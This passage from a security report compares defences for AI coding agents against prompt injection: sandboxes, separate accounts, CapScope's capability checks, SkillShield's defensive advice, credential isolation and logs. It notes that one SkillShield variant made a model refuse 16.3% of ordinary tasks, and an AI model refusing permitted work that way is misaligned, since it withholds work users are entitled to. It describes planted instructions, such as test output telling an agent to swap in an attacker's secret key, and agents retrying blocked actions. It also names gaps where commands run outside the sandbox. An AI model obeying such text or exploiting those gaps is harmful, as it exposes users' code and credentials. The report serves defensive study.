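The larger gap is that Claude Code's sandbox covers only the shell commands the model requests. The harness runs outside it, and so do any commands the harness runs from a settings file. The sandbox would not have contained the Miasma worm when a settings file launched it at the start of a session. Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside a container or a similar boundary to cover those commands too. An outer container would also have helped with the Gemini CLI flaw, in which an attacker's commands ran before the product's own sandbox had started. Anything inside the container remains exposed, including any credentials the agent needs.

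A list of approved websites also has limits, because most programmers would approve GitHub, where the malicious Nx packages posted their victims' passwords.

Sandboxes need some management. Docker, which programmers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it. The user can exempt a program, which then runs with the user's full permissions. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and a rule the user already wrote to avoid prompts can approve the retry automatically. Companies can turn these retries off. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, where it can contact expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

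### A separate account for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an experimental design that isolates agents with the boundary that has long separated people's accounts on a shared computer. The user shares folders with an agent's account as they would with a relative or colleague. The agent gets its own desktop and a restricted view of the user's, and the user can watch it work and take over. Agents must also be signed by a trusted source, so that a harmful one can be revoked and blocked.

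This should keep a hijacked agent from reaching most of what the user stores outside the six shared folders, such as passwords saved in a browser. It does not protect files inside those folders once the user has granted access. In the preview that Microsoft (2025) describes, the agent could also use any application installed for everyone on the computer, and those applications might hold their own data.

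Microsoft doesn't let an agent have more permissions than its user, so an intruder who takes over the user's account gains no extra access on that computer through the agent.

Most of the inconvenience comes from granting access. A user who tires of the consent prompts can choose to always allow access. That choice covers all six folders, so someone who wants help with their holiday photographs may also be sharing their tax returns.

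### Permissions that planted text cannot widen

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to everything an agent does in a session, although different steps need different access. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a failing login system. The main agent has one sub-agent run the tests and another edit the code. An attacker has arranged for the tests to print an official-looking instruction to replace a secret key in the code with one the attacker knows. A typical sandbox would allow the change, because the file is inside the project and the repair requires editing the project's files.

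Their system, CapScope, would block it. It works in three steps.

1. Before the agent opens any file, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
2. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants only those that fall under the ceiling.
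3. Before every action, the harness looks for a matching permission on that sub-agent's own list. If there is none, the action doesn't happen.

Bouras and colleagues call each permission a capability and define it as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a kind of action (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a test of the action's details, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. An agent that holds the set Σ of capabilities may take an action of kind *e* with details *a* only if Σ contains some (*e*, *φ*) for which *φ*(*a*) is true. A sub-agent can receive (*e*, *φ*′) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) such that *φ*′(*a*) implies *φ*(*a*) for every *a*, so delegation can narrow a permission but cannot widen it.

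The harness keeps the list of permissions outside the model's text, so nothing the model reads or writes can change the list. In the example, the sub-agent that runs the tests has no capability for writing, so it cannot replace the key even if it treats everything in the note as true.

The researchers tested CapScope on five small repairs to Python programs. They planted text in five kinds of places, including READMEs, instruction files and test results, and ran each combination three times. They compared CapScope with an unrestricted agent, a fixed list of forbidden actions, and a policy written for each task but shared by all the sub-agents.

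| System | Attacks carried out (of 75) | Repairs completed (of 75) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference. It covered familiar hazards such as password files and mass deletion, but the planted text contained instructions for actions that could be legitimate in another task. This result is a concern for the many companies that rely on similar lists.

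With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the protection came from the check rather than the model's judgement. The model often tried again after a refusal, which accounts for part of the extra time. A person watching might have ended those attempts sooner, but the test did not include one. Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction had left out a permission the task needed. In three others, the agent fixed the program but ran out of time.

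All three successful attacks came through an instruction file. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can get through if a permission is broader than its step requires, or if planted text influences the main agent before it delegates and leads it to request the wrong permissions. CapScope also can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it properly holds, and an approved test command can run hostile code from the project, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

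Another weakness is that the first step assumes file names are safe to read, although the attack on Windsurf used only a file name. Planted text in a file name could influence the prediction that sets the ceiling, and the researchers did not test this. They also used a single inexpensive model, and larger projects would probably need permissions that nobody could predict from a list of file names. Even so, the fall from 33 attacks to three is too large to be due to chance.

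### SkillShield's defensive instructions

In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) leave the agent's permissions unchanged. They use a model to turn examples of known attacks into up to 10,000 characters of advice on recognising and refusing harmful requests, then add this advice to the instructions the agent receives at the start of every session. A company can do this without retraining the agent's model or running a second one alongside it.

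Researchers tested advice as a defence on six models using RedCode, a public collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without a defence, 67.4% of the harmful tasks that involved running code succeeded. General advice covering every kind of attack reduced this to 43.6%. Advice about a single kind of attack reduced it to 14.5%, but only for that kind, so the defender would have to know the kind of attack in advance. The general advice also worked less well when the researchers rephrased the requests as role-play.

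With the general advice, the agents refused only about one of 731 ordinary programming tasks (0.14%) on safety grounds. Some other versions of the advice made them more cautious, and one led a model to refuse 16.3% of the tasks.

| | CapScope | SkillShield, general advice |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without it | 47 of 75 (63%) | 67.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded with it | 3 of 75 (4%) | 43.6% |
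| Effect on ordinary tasks | Completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 | Refused 0.14% of tasks; completion not measured |
| Source of the attack | Text planted in a project | Harmful requests made directly |

CapScope looks far better than SkillShield, but the two tests measured different things. Wu and colleagues gave the agents harmful requests directly, so their results don't show how SkillShield would handle a poisoned README. They also measured whether the agents refused ordinary tasks, but not whether they completed them.

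The difference between the tests matters most when an intruder already has access. CapScope bases its permissions on the user's request, so an intruder who types that request also determines the permissions. An agent with SkillShield might refuse the request, as Claude sometimes did with the Nx malware. For planted text, CapScope has the stronger design because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and it also has the only direct evidence. A company could use CapScope and SkillShield together.

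### Keeping credentials out of reach

An agent can't leak a password that it can't read. The cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while it installs the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts. Planted text therefore can't make the agent reveal them, though a malicious package could presumably still read them during installation.

Claude Code's sandbox can hide credentials from commands or replace them with placeholders. When a command contacts an approved website, a program outside the sandbox swaps in the real credential. A stolen placeholder would be useless to a thief. But a hijacked agent could still misuse the credential on the approved site, for example by deleting a project there. Users also have to list each credential themselves, and the placeholders rely on an experimental feature that decrypts the agent's web traffic.

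Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If the tokens that attackers used against Ionut-Cristian Florescu and Cline had expired within an hour, they would have been useless by the time of the attacks. Short-lived keys take more work to set up, and they don't stop a thief who acts at once or who controls the pipeline that requests new ones. The attackers who published through Red Hat's own pipeline might not have needed to steal a publishing key.

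Companies can also separate agents that read strangers' text from the systems that publish software. The separation has to cover shared files, such as Cline's cache, as well as passwords. A hijacked agent might then post an inappropriate reply to a bug report, but could not send malware to the project's users. No single agent could read a bug report, fix the problem and release the new version unattended, but this seems a minor drawback because most projects receive far more bug reports than they make releases.

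### Records and ways back

Codex can log users' requests, approvals and the results of commands, but only if someone turns logging on. By default, the log omits the wording of requests, which protects privacy but deprives investigators of the evidence they would most want. Microsoft's principles call for a log that reveals any tampering.

For recovery, OpenAI recommends that programmers save their work in version control before giving Codex a task, keep its changes on a separate branch, and save often. Codex's sandbox makes the project's version history read-only, so a hijacked agent would need to leave the sandbox to destroy it. This restriction can also mean that Codex has to ask for approval before saving its own work to version control. Version control covers only the files in a project, so databases and personal documents still need protected backups.

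### How the defences compare

Nobody seems to have tested all these defences against the same attacks, so the comparison below is based on how each one works and on the incidents and experiments already described. Training a model to resist planted text would help mainly in the cases covered by the first column.

| Defence | Misled model | Flaw in the surrounding program | Intruder already inside |
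|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Can stop any command, but people approve most of them | Little help if code runs before the prompt | Little help, because the intruder can approve |
| Automatic review | Stops most attacks in tests, fewer when the attacker adapts | Little help if code runs before the review | May block destructive orders, but takes the intruder for the user |
| Sandbox around shell commands | Limits the files and websites a command can reach | Little help, because the harness runs outside it | Little help, because the intruder can run commands without the agent |
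| Container around the whole agent | Limits commands and the agent's other tools | Contains hostile settings and plug-ins | Little help outside the container |
| Separate account | Protects whatever the user hasn't shared | Limits harm from code that runs under the agent's account | Denies the intruder extra access, if the agent has no more than its user |
| CapScope | Blocks actions the current step doesn't need | No help if the flaw bypasses its checks | Little help, because permissions follow the intruder's request |
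| SkillShield | Untested against planted text | No help, because the model isn't involved | Makes the agent refuse some harmful orders |
| Short-lived, separated credentials | Limit what the agent can leak or publish | Limit what the attacker's code can steal | Limit how far and how long the intruder can spread |
| Protected logs and backups | Help with investigation and recovery | Help with investigation and recovery | Help, if the intruder can't alter them |
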